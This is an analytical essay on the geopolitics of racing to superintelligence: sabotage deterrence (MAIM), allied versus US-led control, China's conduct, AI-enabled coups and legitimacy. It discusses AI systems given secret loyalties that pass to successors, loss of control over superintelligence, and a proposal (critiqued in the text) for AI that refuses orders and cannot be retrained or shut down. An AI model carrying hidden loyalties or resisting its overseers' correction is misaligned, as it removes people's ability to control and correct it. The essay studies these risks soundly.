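Here I is the cost of attacking, D is the damage from retaliation, and π is the chance of destroying the enemy's weapons before it can use them. If I is 1 and D is 100, an attacker with a 90% chance of success gains from attacking only if the prize is worth more than about 12. With a 10% chance, the prize must be worth more than 910. In the paper's model of an AGI race, the loser can't retaliate once the winner's AI works, so the threat that keeps nuclear powers cautious disappears. Fearon would dispute that, since he expects nuclear weapons to survive superintelligence. But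 a government that believed the model would want to act before its rival finished building its AI.

Under MAIM, a rival would begin with spying and covert sabotage, go on to open cyberattacks, and fire missiles at data centres only as a last resort. Each step would serve as a warning to stop. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to agree on which projects are intolerable, inspect one another's data centres, and build data centres away from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) gives fully autonomous AI research as an example of what would clearly justify sabotage.

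Critics question whether the threat would deter anyone. Iskander Rehman and two RAND colleagues argue that a state loses its project whether it gives in or suffers the attack, so it might as well continue and hope to avoid the attack. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the state would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow it down, and that others could infer its plans from its refusal to negotiate. This is a fair defence of MAIM as a way to delay a project, though the full name, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, implies more than delay.

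Deterrence also requires rivals to see each other's progress in AI. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) warns that counting chips and data centres may reveal little about that progress, because much of it comes from better methods. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised American officials in January 2025. A spy agency could miss such a breakthrough, or mistake a new cloud-computing service for a superintelligence project and set off an unnecessary attack. The spying that MAIM relies on could also help a country steal the technology.

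A limit on autonomous research would be especially hard to monitor. Outsiders know what share of Google DeepMind's code changes still needs a person only because the company published the figure. A rival would need someone inside the laboratory to find out when that share had fallen to zero.

*Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also warns that if AI improved itself from human level to superintelligence in days or weeks, rivals would have no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put this at months or years. Nobody has yet seen AI improve itself in this way, so a cautious government would have to plan for the shorter time and might attack earlier.

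In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that states would reach the point of attacking. They argue that the United States and China are only months apart in AI, so neither may be able to gain a decisive lead, and that their governments may lack the foresight for such aggressive measures. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that automated research could quickly turn a lead of a few months into an enormous one, and that spies and military hackers need little encouragement to target a rival's technology.

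Better security could make a rival more likely to attack. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by two of Rendall's co-authors, notes that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other covert sabotage, only missile threats would remain. Every Western arrangement faces this problem, because the security that protects model weights from theft also removes the rival's milder options. Katzke and Futerman describe the same dilemma, in which the US loses its lead if China can steal the American work, and China has more reason to attack if it cannot.

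### Would sharing control make sabotage less likely?

MAIM is meant to deter a bid for dominance by one side, and China could see a project run by nine American allies and partners as the work of one side. Hendrycks and colleagues reject a Western monopoly on superintelligence because they do not expect rivals to do nothing while it is built, and they treat an international consortium modelled on CERN as a variant of the monopoly strategy.

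Sharing control also would not ease the fear that the AI will escape, because an uncontrolled superintelligence would endanger China no matter which countries had approved it. Hendrycks and Khoja think even a country's allies would be gravely worried if that country let AI design its own successors. Some allies might therefore quietly want to slow a US-led project, whereas allies in a joint project could object through official channels. Sharing control probably reduces the number of possible saboteurs more than it sways the most dangerous one.

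If allies had separate AI capability, destroying an American data centre would achieve less because a European project could carry on, so a rival would have to attack several countries or none. It would also have more projects to watch. AI Frontiers argues that development spread over many laboratories and sites would stretch intelligence agencies, making both missed breakthroughs and false alarms more likely. An ally far behind the US would add little to China's fears, but it might gain a lot from any secrets the US shared with it, and China could not easily tell how much.

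Under supply leverage, a rival could try to slow the American project without attacking anyone. It could press the Dutch or South Korean government to delay deliveries to the United States by offering better trade terms or threatening worse ones. This would be much less dangerous than a missile strike, though Washington might regard a successful attempt as sabotage.

### Can nine governments plan a surprise attack?

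Belfield gives the main argument that an allied project would frighten rivals less. An adversary might fear that one national leader could secretly decide to attack it with advanced AI. He thinks the adversary would fear a joint project less, because it would be hard to secretly persuade allies and companies to take part.

His own design weakens the argument, because Washington would make the final decisions and an American president would not have to persuade anybody. Allies might object if they learned what the president planned, but only if American officials told them or the allies' own people noticed. Forethought's proposal is more reassuring, because deploying a model would need allied votes. But a model that the founders had approved for cyber defence might also be able to attack, and the US could then misuse it without a new vote.

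Several governments can also keep a secret. In October 1956, British, French and Israeli officials met at Sèvres, near Paris, and agreed that Israel would attack Egypt so that Britain and France could intervene, posing as peacemakers. They hid the plan even from the United States, their most powerful partner, and Israel invaded five days later. Nine governments would find such a plan harder to hide than three did. This one soon became known, but only after Egypt had been attacked.

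A large alliance may not look peaceful from outside either. NATO had 16 members in November 1983, when some Soviet officials feared that its Able Archer exercise was cover for a nuclear attack. Historians disagree about how serious the alarm was, but some in Moscow evidently thought an attack was possible even though NATO had to consult so many governments. China may likewise not distinguish sharply between the United States and its friends. Patell and Guest cite research on Chinese military writers who treated Google DeepMind's success at the board game Go as part of American state power, although the company was American-owned but based in London.

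Belfield's stronger point is that a joint project could pass China some of the information it would have to give its own members about when a training run would start, how long it would last and how much computing power it would use. It could also share edited risk assessments and test results. Because the members would increase their investment in stages, none of them could easily hide a second project of similar size. China could check what it was told against satellite images and its own spying, so it would not have to trust the partners' motives to find the information useful.

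The leaks that worry supporters of a US-led advantage could also lower the risk of war. China could more easily penetrate a project with officials from nine countries, so it would be less likely to be surprised by the project's progress and more likely to steal from it. Someone who mainly fears war might accept that tradeoff, but someone who thinks safety work needs a long lead probably would not.

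### Promises a rival could believe

The United States could also try to reassure China by promising not to dominate it. Patell and Guest give two reasons why China might not believe this. First, the promise has to hold after the balance of power has changed. A penalty that would deter Washington today, such as a damaged reputation, might seem trivial compared with what the United States could gain from a decisive lead. Second, intentions change. A new president might be less restrained, and the same president might become more ambitious once domination looked possible.

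Shared control mostly reduces the risk that intentions will change. A new American president could not redirect the project alone if five other founding governments had to agree, and all six are unlikely to turn aggressive at once unless a shared crisis pushed them to. Shared control helps less with the shift in power, because the allies' controls might fail just when the US became strong enough to ignore them.

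Patell and Guest call steps that would make trampling extremely difficult or impossible "foreclosure guarantees". The encrypted weights and shutdown switches in Forethought's plan might qualify, but US allies would hold the keys. Those allies might stop the US from bullying Germany and still agree to coerce China. A switch would reassure Beijing much more if China controlled it, but every Western government would then have to worry about China using it during a crisis.

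The two also argue that the purpose of restraint is to avoid a war that would be terrible for the United States even if it won, not to do America's enemies a favour. During the Cold War, Washington sometimes designed its nuclear forces to keep the balance stable, giving up some ability to win a nuclear war.

### A bloc with all the chips

An allied project might look less aggressive but be more likely to succeed. Belfield expected it to have a clear lead because its members are the main producers of advanced chips. He admitted that adversaries who could not buy or make such chips might feel that the project threatened their security and the survival of their governments. The earlier example shows how the two effects could cancel out:

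| Project | Gains a decisive lead | Would then trample China | Attack would stop it | Risk removed by attacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | 50% | 50% | 50% | 12.5 points |
| Allied, same chance of a lead | 50% | 30% | 50% | 7.5 points |
| Allied, better chance of a lead | 90% | 30% | 50% | 13.5 points |
| Allied, better chance, scattered sites | 90% | 30% | 25% | 6.8 points |

In the third row, China trusts the allies more than it trusts the United States alone, but has slightly more reason to attack because their project is so likely to win. Scattering the data centres reverses this by making an attack less likely to work. An attack on several countries would also start a larger war, which gives China another reason not to attack. None of these percentages is an estimate, but they show that Belfield's argument holds only if the allies' greater trustworthiness outweighs their greater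 strength.

The oil embargo against Japan shows the danger of a bloc controlling something a rival needs. In July 1941 the United States froze Japan's assets, and Britain and the Dutch authorities took similar steps, which together cut off most of Japan's imported oil. Japanese leaders complained of encirclement, feared their navy would run out of fuel, and went to war with all three powers in December. The need for several governments to agree did not make the embargo less frightening, because once they had agreed, Japan had nowhere else to buy oil.

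The comparison is imperfect. Japan was already waging a war of conquest in China and could have tried to recover its oil supply by withdrawing. China today makes some AI chips of its own, and a chip shortage would not immobilise its navy. But Forethought's plan would end all AI-related trade with countries outside the agreement, which goes much further than limiting sales of the best chips. The benefits it offers to countries in good standing would soften this, but only if China had a real chance to qualify.

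A US-led advantage does not avoid this problem, since Washington has already persuaded the Netherlands and Japan to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China. But those governments still decide for themselves, so China can hope to change their minds without having to break a treaty, as it would if one bound every supplier.

### Is a world with one great power peaceful?

Political scientists have a related dispute about the years after the Soviet collapse, when the United States had no equal. In *The Stability of a Unipolar World* (1999), William Wohlforth argued that such a world is peaceful because the leader is too strong for anyone to challenge. Great powers have often fought because they disagreed over who should lead or misjudged each other's strength. In his view, a very clear lead removes both causes, and weaker states find it safer to get along with the leader than to ally against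 it.

Nuno Monteiro replied in *Unrest Assured* (2011) that having only one great power changes which wars happen but does not bring peace. He agreed that it rules out war between great powers, but the leader can still fight smaller states, and they can fight one another. A small state at odds with the leader has no powerful protector, so it may seek nuclear weapons, and the leader may then attack to stop it. By his count, the United States had been at war for 13 of the 22 years since the end of the Cold War, or 59%, while great powers spent 18% of their years at war when there were several of them and 16% when there were two.

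Monteiro's comparison covers only one country in one short period, which included the long wars after the attacks of 11 September 2001. It measures time at war, so a year of fighting in Iraq counts as much as a year of the Second World War. People who mainly fear a nuclear war between superpowers can therefore accept his figures and still side with Wohlforth.

Neither theory covers the period in which a country becomes dominant, which for AI is probably the most dangerous period. The United States became the only superpower because the Soviet Union collapsed, so no rival had to decide whether to stop an American project that was about to leave it behind. The calm between great powers in the 1990s is therefore little evidence that China would accept a growing American lead in AI, though it might accept an established one.

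Monteiro's argument about isolated states applies better to AI. Governments without a protector had reasons to seek nuclear weapons, and those that also lacked access to advanced AI would have the same reasons to steal model weights or rush to build a dangerous system. If the American lead were large enough, China could be in that position too, but with a nuclear arsenal. Allies that could restrain the United States might help if isolated states could appeal to them. France and Germany gave Iraq some support in 2003, which did not prevent the invasion, but an ally with a binding veto could do more.

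A distributed advantage fits Wohlforth's theory less well, because he thinks peace comes from an unmistakable lead. Rivals might test a coalition that looked as if it could split. But a rival that hopes to split the coalition has a better option than a desperate attack.

### What China has done so far

The preventive motive assumes that Chinese leaders think superintelligence could decide who dominates the world. Rendall and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that China was not obviously talking or acting, at least in public, as if it was trying to build superintelligence before the United States. They saw little of the secrecy that surrounded the nuclear arms race. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, whom they cite, blames American companies and officials for creating almost all of the story that China is racing to build superintelligence. Washington has also been inconsistent, allowing Nvidia to sell its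 H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

China's official plans stress using AI throughout the economy. In August 2025 its cabinet called for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70% of their potential users by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. Chinese companies also keep publishing the weights of some of their best models. If the government expected a lead of a few months to be decisive, it would probably stop them.

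China's 2017 national plan set the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030, and in September 2025 the head of Alibaba spoke openly of building superintelligence. A secret Chinese government project might leave no public trace, but it would still need many chips, and China has far less computing power than the United States.

So far China has answered American pressure mostly with trade measures and diplomacy. In October 2025 it announced broad export controls on rare earths, metals used in magnets, weapons and chipmaking equipment, then suspended them for a year after Trump met Xi Jinping. It has also promoted its own AI organisation. When the EU moved to join Pax Silica in 2026, the state newspaper Global Times warned Europeans that they would lose their AI independence. Beijing was trying to pull America's partners away, which suggests it thought it could still divide the coalition.

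China's behaviour is much milder than the preventive motive predicts, but it only shows how China reacts to a small American lead. A Western project that openly aimed for a decisive lead, whether run by one government or nine, might convince Beijing that it really is in a race.

### The case against seeking either advantage

Some writers argue that nobody should build superintelligence until people know how to control it, and that choosing between a US-led and a distributed advantage distracts from this better option. Rendall and colleagues warn that a country that joins the race could lose it, provoke a war, or win and then lose control of the AI. Having more Western governments in charge would not remove any of these risks.

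In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman start from the assumptions of people who want to race. If superintelligence can defeat every army, losing control of it would be a catastrophe, and rivals would have good reason to attack before it was ready. So the more valuable the prize, the more dangerous the race. They compare the choice to a game in which each country either holds back or races:

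| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 10 each | US 0, China 2 |
| **US races** | US 2, China 0 | 1 each |

This is a trust dilemma. Each side would rather hold back if the other does, and races only out of fear that the other will race. With these numbers, the US should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that China will too. Even imperfect inspections could provide that much confidence.

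The result depends heavily on how much winning alone is worth. If it were worth 9.5 instead of 2, the US would need to be about 67% sure that China would hold back. If it were worth 12, racing would be the better choice whatever China did, and the game would become a prisoner's dilemma, in which agreements collapse unless someone enforces them. So the disagreement with Aschenbrenner is over how likely the winner is to survive and keep its freedom. Katzke and Futerman concede that a government may rationally take the risk. In one of their examples, a US government that cared only about national survival would build superintelligence because it sees a 10% chance of losing control if it does and a 20% chance that China will build it otherwise.

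Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns against uncontrolled AI, similarly criticized the allied version in *The Hopium Wars* (2024). Amodei had proposed that an "entente" of democracies use a lead in AI to gain military superiority, then offer other countries a share of the benefits. Tegmark called this a suicide race because, he argued, everyone would lose if anyone built superintelligence before learning to control it. He wanted the US and China each to impose safety standards on its own companies out of self-interest, then press other countries to follow. Meanwhile, they could develop AI tools for particular fields such as medicine.

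Alex Amadori and others, some of whom also worked on the account of the three doctrines, have proposed that middle powers lead a coalition to prevent superintelligence. Its members would agree not to build it and would restrict trade with countries that refused to join. Staying out would become more expensive as the coalition grew, until even the superpowers had reason to join.

This plan would require the allies to make the United States give up something it badly wants, which they have struggled to do in every other arrangement. An alliance able to stop American superintelligence could presumably also demand a vote over it. The allies would have even less leverage over China, which depends less on their protection. But the plan has one advantage over an allied project: both superpowers would face the same demands, so China could support it without helping the West to win.

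Supporters of a Western lead reply that an agreement would be too easy to break. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would be hard to hide, because it would need enormous data centres that satellites can see. They accept that monitoring would become harder if developers could split training among many sites or use far fewer chips. Rendall and colleagues also expect better methods to eventually make superintelligence possible on widely available hardware. An agreement might therefore allow years of safety research without being a permanent solution.

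They have more confidence in countries sharing safety research. No government wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence, so each has a reason to share methods of preventing that. During the Cold War, the United States similarly shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The West could share safety methods under either a US-led or a distributed arrangement without giving up its lead, although some methods might also help a rival build more capable AI.

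Two proposals from RAND researchers aim to lower the danger even if nobody agrees to stop. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare defences against an enemy's AI-enabled weapons, so that falling behind temporarily would be less frightening. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (Mazarr) adds mutual restraint and assurances to resilience, as an alternative to threats of preventive war. If both superpowers expected to survive a period in second place, neither would have much reason to strike first. But resilience takes years to build and would be of little use against a decisive lead.

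How Western countries divide control of frontier AI would affect the chances of a pause in its development. If the US alone controlled Western frontier AI, the US government could negotiate with China and order its own companies to stop. Members of a joint project would take longer to agree on a position, but a new US president would find it harder to abandon. If several allies had frontier AI of their own, each would have to accept inspections, and China would be unlikely to stop while any of them continued.

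## Abuse of power and legitimacy

A Western project that avoided war with China could still end in tyranny if its leaders used the AI against their own citizens or to rule other countries. Past rulers who tried this needed many people to carry out their orders, and some of those people refused. Advanced AI could carry out many such orders instead.

### Orders that nobody can refuse

On the night of 3 December 2024, South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent soldiers to parliament. The special forces commander later testified that Yoon had told him to drag the legislators out, an order he did not follow. Enough legislators got inside to vote against martial law, and Yoon lifted it about six hours after declaring it.

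Officials have also protected American elections by refusing to help overturn them. In January 2021, President Trump asked Georgia's top election official to "find" enough votes to reverse Trump's defeat there and pressed Vice President Mike Pence to reject other states' results, but both men refused.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar explained in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 Forethought report, how AI could remove this protection. Drones and robots would not hesitate as soldiers do, and a ministry run by AI would have few officials left to resign, stall or call a journalist. The report describes three dangers:

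- A leader could openly order AI systems that obey him personally, and use them to replace soldiers and officials.
- Someone at an AI company could give its systems a secret loyalty. If those systems then designed their successors, they could pass the loyalty on.
- A few people could get sole use of AI that is far better than anyone else's at hacking, strategy or weapons design.

A president is best placed to do the first and a company's leaders the second. None of this is possible with today's armed forces, which still depend on people at every level. But a plotter would need only enough machines to overpower the people who refused to take part. Power could also shift more slowly and without a coup if a small group came to own most of the economy or controlled the AI that citizens and legislators relied on for information.

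Nuclear weapons already give one person a great deal of power. Sterre van Buuren's *The democratic cost of nuclear weapons* recounts Richard Nixon's boast in 1974 that he could pick up a telephone and, 25 minutes later, millions of people would be dead. Like every president since 1945, he had the sole legal authority to start a nuclear war. But other people had to carry out the order, which provided an informal check. In Nixon's last days in office, his defence secretary, James Schlesinger, reportedly told commanders to consult him before acting on anything unusual from the White House. If AI carried out the orders instead of people, a defence secretary could not check a president's power by warning commanders.

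### Deudney's case for dividing power

In *Bounding Power*, the political scientist Daniel Deudney gives a general reason to keep such power divided. In his reading of Western political thought since ancient Greece, people are secure only if they avoid both anarchy, where no authority can stop them from attacking one another, and hierarchy, where nobody can stop a single authority from attacking them. He calls the alternative "negarchy", an order in which the members restrain each other.

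Takashi Inoguchi (2008), in a review of Deudney's *Bounding Power*, explains that the restraints can be physical, such as a mountain range or a lack of advanced weapons, or built by people. When weapons reach further, mountains and oceans protect less, so people have to build restraints over a wider area. Deudney concludes that nuclear weapons have made a mutually restraining world government necessary.

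Deudney's main example of negarchy is the early United States, which divided armed force as well as legal authority. The states kept their own militias, and the federal army was small. Deudney's subject is nuclear weapons, so applying his terms to AI is an analogy, but a useful one. An ally's vote in a joint project is a share of legal authority. A shutdown switch, a piece of the encrypted weights or a separate AI project is closer to a militia, because an ally could use it against a government that had stopped respecting votes.

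The drawback of distributing power is that members strong enough to resist a tyrant can also resist a legitimate government. In 1861, for example, the southern US states used their militias to help fight a civil war in defence of slavery.

Some people who share Deudney's fear of nuclear war think mutual restraint is too weak. Campbell Craig, in *Solving the Nuclear Dilemma*, contrasts Deudney with a "Weberian" school that insists on an authoritative world state, named after Max Weber, who defined a state by its monopoly on legitimate force. Deudney (2024), in *Nuclear One-Worldisms, Planetary Vulnerability and Whole Earth Security*, notes that others reject a world state because it could become a despotism that is hard to check. Supporters of an American free hand argue much like the Weberians that only one strong enforcer can stop the spread of dangerous AI.

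Inoguchi's review makes two criticisms of Deudney that also apply to AI. Deudney does not make clear how the world would get to such a government without a lot of violence or a rigid hierarchy, the things it is meant to prevent. He also draws on one Western tradition and plays down similar ideas elsewhere. An alliance of Western governments could fully restrain its own members and still not protect anyone outside it.

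### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 the American government clashed with Anthropic over the company's limits on military use of its AI. Anthropic's contracts barred the armed forces from using its model, Claude, for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, told his officials to write "any lawful use" into AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's Dario Amodei three days to accept, and the company refused. Less than a week later Hegseth formally declared Claude a significant supply-chain risk, and the Pentagon then ordered its removal within 180 days. This chronology comes from Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a news report based on the court's opinion.

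Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, and two courts reached opposite conclusions. In August Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, struck down one designation because she found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its views on AI safety. She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban on the company and Hegseth's order that no military contractor do business with it. But on 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation two to one, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority rejected the claim of retaliation and accepted Hegseth's concern that an "overly constrained" AI might shut down during a military operation and make it fail.

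On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even those that show no sign of hostility (petition quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). It also complained that Hegseth had skipped the notice and the chance to respond that Congress required. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), Samuel Morse wrote on 20 November that he thought the full court would probably grant a rehearing, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

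The Pentagon can reasonably argue that it has the stronger democratic claim, because voters choose the president, who chooses the defence secretary, while nobody elected Anthropic's executives to decide how the country fights. Hegseth also asked only for lawful uses, so the dispute was nothing like a coup. In *The AI Balance of Power*, however, Adam Segal criticises the designation as an apparent attempt to punish Anthropic and intimidate other technology companies. He points out that American forces were using Claude in operations in Iran at the time, which is hard to reconcile with Claude being a serious security risk.

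Whoever was right, the dispute shows that one company's contract terms cannot restrain the government for long, because the Pentagon can buy from a competitor and already had contracts with Google, OpenAI and xAI. A company's refusal would be a real obstacle only if its rivals also refused, or if its AI were much better than theirs.

The evidence on the courts is mixed. Lin ruled against the president and the defence secretary on several points, which a judge in an authoritarian state would not dare to do. But more than eight months after Hegseth's decision, the courts had not settled whether it was lawful. At the pace METR measured in November, the length of tasks that AI can do would grow about fivefold in that time. Judges can issue temporary orders much faster, but these only work if officials obey them.

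### How sturdy the democracies are

Forethought's impression that many middle-power democracies look more robust than the United States has some support from the organisations that rate democracies. The Economist Intelligence Unit, a British research company, scores countries from 0 to 10 and calls those above 8 "full democracies". Its scores for 2024 for the nine countries that would found Forethought's joint project were:

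| Country | Democracy score, 2024 |
|---|---|
| New Zealand | 9.61 |
| Netherlands | 9.00 |
| Australia | 8.85 |
| Germany | 8.73 |
| Canada | 8.69 |
| Japan | 8.48 |
| United Kingdom | 8.34 |
| United States | 7.85 |
| South Korea | 7.75 |

These scores describe the year before Trump's second term, and later assessments of the United States are lower. In surveys by Bright Line Watch, political scientists at American universities gave American democracy an average rating of 67 out of 100 in November 2024 and 55 in February 2025. In March 2026 the Swedish research institute V-Dem stopped classifying the United States as a liberal democracy, a status the country had held for more than 50 years.

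Such ratings depend heavily on experts' opinions, and the experts may share a political outlook. The political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng argued in 2024 that more objective measures, such as how often governments lose elections, showed little sign of a worldwide decline in democracy. Their data ended before Trump returned to office, so this evidence does not settle the argument about the United States.

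A rating is also a poor guide to what would happen in a crisis. South Korea has the lowest score in the table, partly because of Yoon's martial law, but its legislators and soldiers defeated him overnight. Still, the scores give some reason to think that most of the other founders would oppose a president who turned against democracy. The founders' governments can change too, and a 20-year project would need to survive elections in all nine countries.

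### What an allied brake is worth

A simple formula shows how much the allies could reduce the danger from American leaders:

abuse risk = p × [d + (1 − d) × g]

Here p is the chance that US leaders try to abuse the AI, d is the chance that the allies' brake fails when they do, and g is the chance that the brake works but enough allies go along with the abuse. Suppose p is 10%:

| Arrangement | Brake fails (d) | Allies go along (g) | Abuse risk |
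|---|---|---|---|
| US alone | No brake | No allies | 10% |
| Weak brake | 50% | Near zero | About 5% |
| Strong brake | 10% | Near zero | About 1% |
| Strong brake, compliant allies | 10% | 20% | 2.8% |

In the last row, the brake fails in 10% of attempts. In the other 90%, the allies could stop the abuse but choose not to one time in five, which adds 18 percentage points. So 28% of attempts succeed, and with a 10% chance of an attempt, the overall chance of successful abuse is 2.8%.

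Adding allies lowers g, the chance that enough of them go along with an abuse, but it doesn't make the brake more reliable. If each ally has an independent 20% chance of going along, g is about 10% when the US needs two of three allies and about 1% when it needs five of eight. With a brake that fails half the time, moving from three allies to eight cuts the abuse risk only from 5.5% to 5.1%. Keeping the three allies and giving them a brake that fails one time in ten cuts it to 1.9%. A new member therefore helps most if it makes the brake harder to defeat, for example by hosting data centres that the project cannot do without.

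The brake has to work against a president who is prepared to seize power. Such a president would also be among the most willing to send troops into a data centre, so d could be high even if allied vetoes had worked smoothly for years. Shutdown switches and split weights are meant to lower d, but they have the weaknesses already described. A brake that looked reliable would also lower p, because leaders who expected to fail might not try.

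Assuming that g is near zero would be unwise. Six of the nine founders supported the invasion of Iraq. Allies that rely on American troops might also keep quiet about abuses inside the United States, especially if Washington offered them cheaper AI or better weapons in return. They would have more reason to resist if they were the next victims.

The formula fits shared control best. With separate capability, the check is the allies' own AI, which works only if it is nearly as good as the American AI. Separate capability also creates more places where a leader could seize power. If each of nine governments with frontier AI had a 2% chance of falling to a coup, there would be about a 17% chance that at least one did. But a dictator with one of nine comparable AI systems would face eight strong opponents, which a dictator with the only superintelligence would not. Under supply leverage, d would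 be high against a sudden coup, because withholding chipmaking machines takes months to have an effect and a coup can succeed within days.

### Abuse by the whole alliance

The formula leaves out the possibility that all the allies abuse their power together. In 1884 and 1885, 14 states met in Berlin and agreed on rules for claiming territory in Africa, which were meant to keep the colonial powers from fighting one another. No African ruler took part. The colonial powers restrained each other to some extent, but this did not protect Africans.

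An AI alliance could similarly divide the benefits fairly among its members while dictating terms to everyone else. In the example with a strong brake and compliant allies, the alliance reduces the risk of American abuse by 7.2 percentage points. If there were more than a 7.2% chance that the members would jointly dominate the rest of the world, abuse of some kind would be more likely with the alliance than with the US alone. The two kinds of abuse may not be equally bad, because nine elected governments might impose unfair trade terms and still be much less cruel than one dictator.

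### An AI that would refuse

Training AI to refuse illegal orders could restore some of the protection that soldiers and officials used to provide. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want AI developers and governments to adopt rules against AI helping with coups, and to have independent experts check AI systems for secret loyalties.

The natural objection, and Hegseth's concern in the Anthropic case, is that an AI that can refuse an illegal order may also refuse a legal one by mistake, perhaps in the middle of a battle. Commanders accept this risk with human soldiers, who sometimes misjudge orders. But if thousands of drones run the same model, one misjudgement could stop them all at once. Someone also has to decide what the AI counts as illegal, and if the president's lawyers decide, the AI will not be much of a check on the president.

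In its 2026 essay on middle powers, Forethought applies the same idea to relations between countries. Its main plan is for middle powers to stay strong enough to bargain. As a fallback, it proposes that they should demand that any American superintelligence be unable to help attack them or interfere with their sovereignty. The US could still protect itself and grow as rich as it liked, and would give up only the ability to do these things to its allies. In exchange, other countries would cooperate with it and have no reason to threaten its data centres.

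The author thinks this could fail because the refusal is so hard to make permanent. The US could retrain the AI, switch it off, build a stronger one or destroy the data centres it runs on. To prevent this, Americans would have to permanently hand military and political power to the AI, which might well seem insane to them. It would also be disastrous if the AI had the wrong aims, since nobody could correct it.

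Other countries would struggle to check that the promise was real. They would need to inspect the training, and also to know whether people and other AI systems could together overpower the finished model. Forethought compares judging this to predicting who would win a civil war. It expects that, at best, the US would gradually give more control to AI that refuses such orders, with no clear point at which people could no longer take it back. It suggests that, in the meantime, middle powers ask to see the rules that govern powerful AI in the US government and argue for military AI that obeys international law.

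### Who has to consent

A government could avoid every abuse described so far and still have no right to make decisions for the world. American voters can authorise their president to act for the United States. People in Germany or Kenya cannot vote in American elections, but a US decision to deploy superintelligence could change their lives just as much.

A common principle holds that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. The philosopher Robert Goodin pointed out in 2007 that this principle, taken seriously, would give nearly everyone a vote on nearly everything. In 2006, Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane proposed a more practical standard for global institutions. It requires that democratic states keep consenting to the institution, that the institution not commit serious injustices, and that it do more good than the feasible alternatives. Buchanan and Keohane gave little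 weight to a dictator's consent because he does not speak for the people he rules.

By that standard, a joint project of several democracies has a better claim to legitimacy than a purely American one, provided that members can withdraw their consent. If leaving meant giving up their money and their access to AI, it would be hard to tell whether they still agreed. Buchanan and Keohane also wanted outsiders to have enough information to challenge what an institution does. Providing that information would be difficult for a heavily guarded AI laboratory, whether one country or several ran it.

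Private companies have the weakest claim to legitimacy. In its note on world government, Forethought argues that corporate boards were not designed or tested for holding political power. A chief executive might outwit or ignore the directors, and even a board that kept control would answer to shareholders, who are a small part of society. Forethought expects that if the government took over the company to prevent this, the government would act hastily and without involving allies.

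### Why consent affects safety

Consent makes it easier to enforce limits on dangerous AI. The psychologist Tom Tyler surveyed 1,575 people in Chicago for his 1990 book *Why People Obey the Law*. Their belief that the police and courts had a right to be obeyed was a better predictor of whether they followed the law than their expectation of being caught. Tyler studied individuals, but states can also resent rules that others impose on them. India never signed the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which lets five countries keep nuclear weapons and forbids them to all other members. After India's nuclear tests in 1998, Jaswant Singh, a senior adviser to the prime minister, called this arrangement "nuclear apartheid".

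About 190 countries joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty despite its unequal terms. They got help with civilian nuclear power and some assurance that their neighbours would not build bombs. So an AI project may be able to win countries' cooperation without giving each one a vote, as long as it offers them something worthwhile in return for accepting limits.

Scientists can also withhold their consent. In 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and Google let the contract lapse. An international project might avoid some of these protests. But Google now supplies AI to the Pentagon again, so such protests may not have a lasting effect. As AI systems do more AI research by themselves, a project will depend less on people's willingness to work on it.

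Countries also have less reason to steal from or attack a project they accept. This benefit depends on whether the countries most able to do harm accept it. Approval from Canada and New Zealand would improve a project's standing among democracies but might make no difference to China.

### Democracies or the whole world

Forethought prefers a coalition of democracies to a global body, even though broader consent may make a project safer, for three reasons. The United States would probably refuse to give up as much power as a global body would require, and pressing hard for one could lead it to proceed alone. Moving from one ruler to a coalition also brings most of the gain in representation. Finally, neither a coalition nor a global body would give a vote to future generations, animals or digital minds, which Forethought thinks make up most of the beings whose interests count.

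The third reason, which is more controversial, is Forethought's conclusion that global democracy might make authoritarian rule more likely. In a survey of 24 countries, 64% of respondents thought it would be good for a strong leader or the armed forces to run their country, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join a multilateral AGI project.

The survey is weak evidence for this because people answered about their own country, and someone who wants a strong leader at home may strongly oppose a foreign one. Governments cast the votes in most global bodies, and many of those governments are already authoritarian, which is a better reason to worry than their citizens' survey answers. The figure for the coalition's likely members is not very reassuring either, since nearly a third of their people are open to the kind of rule the coalition is supposed to prevent.

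The obvious objection is that most of humanity would have no vote, since the nine founders have about 9% of the world's population. Forethought rejects the rule of one vote per country partly because it would give people in about 100 small countries at least 100 times as much voting power each as Americans. But its own plan has a similar imbalance in favor of Americans. The US would hold 52 points for about 340 million people. Countries in good standing would share ten points, which would represent about 7.4 billion people if every country outside the founding group qualified. Each American would then have more than 100 times the voting power of each person in those countries, unless those countries' governments bought extra shares.

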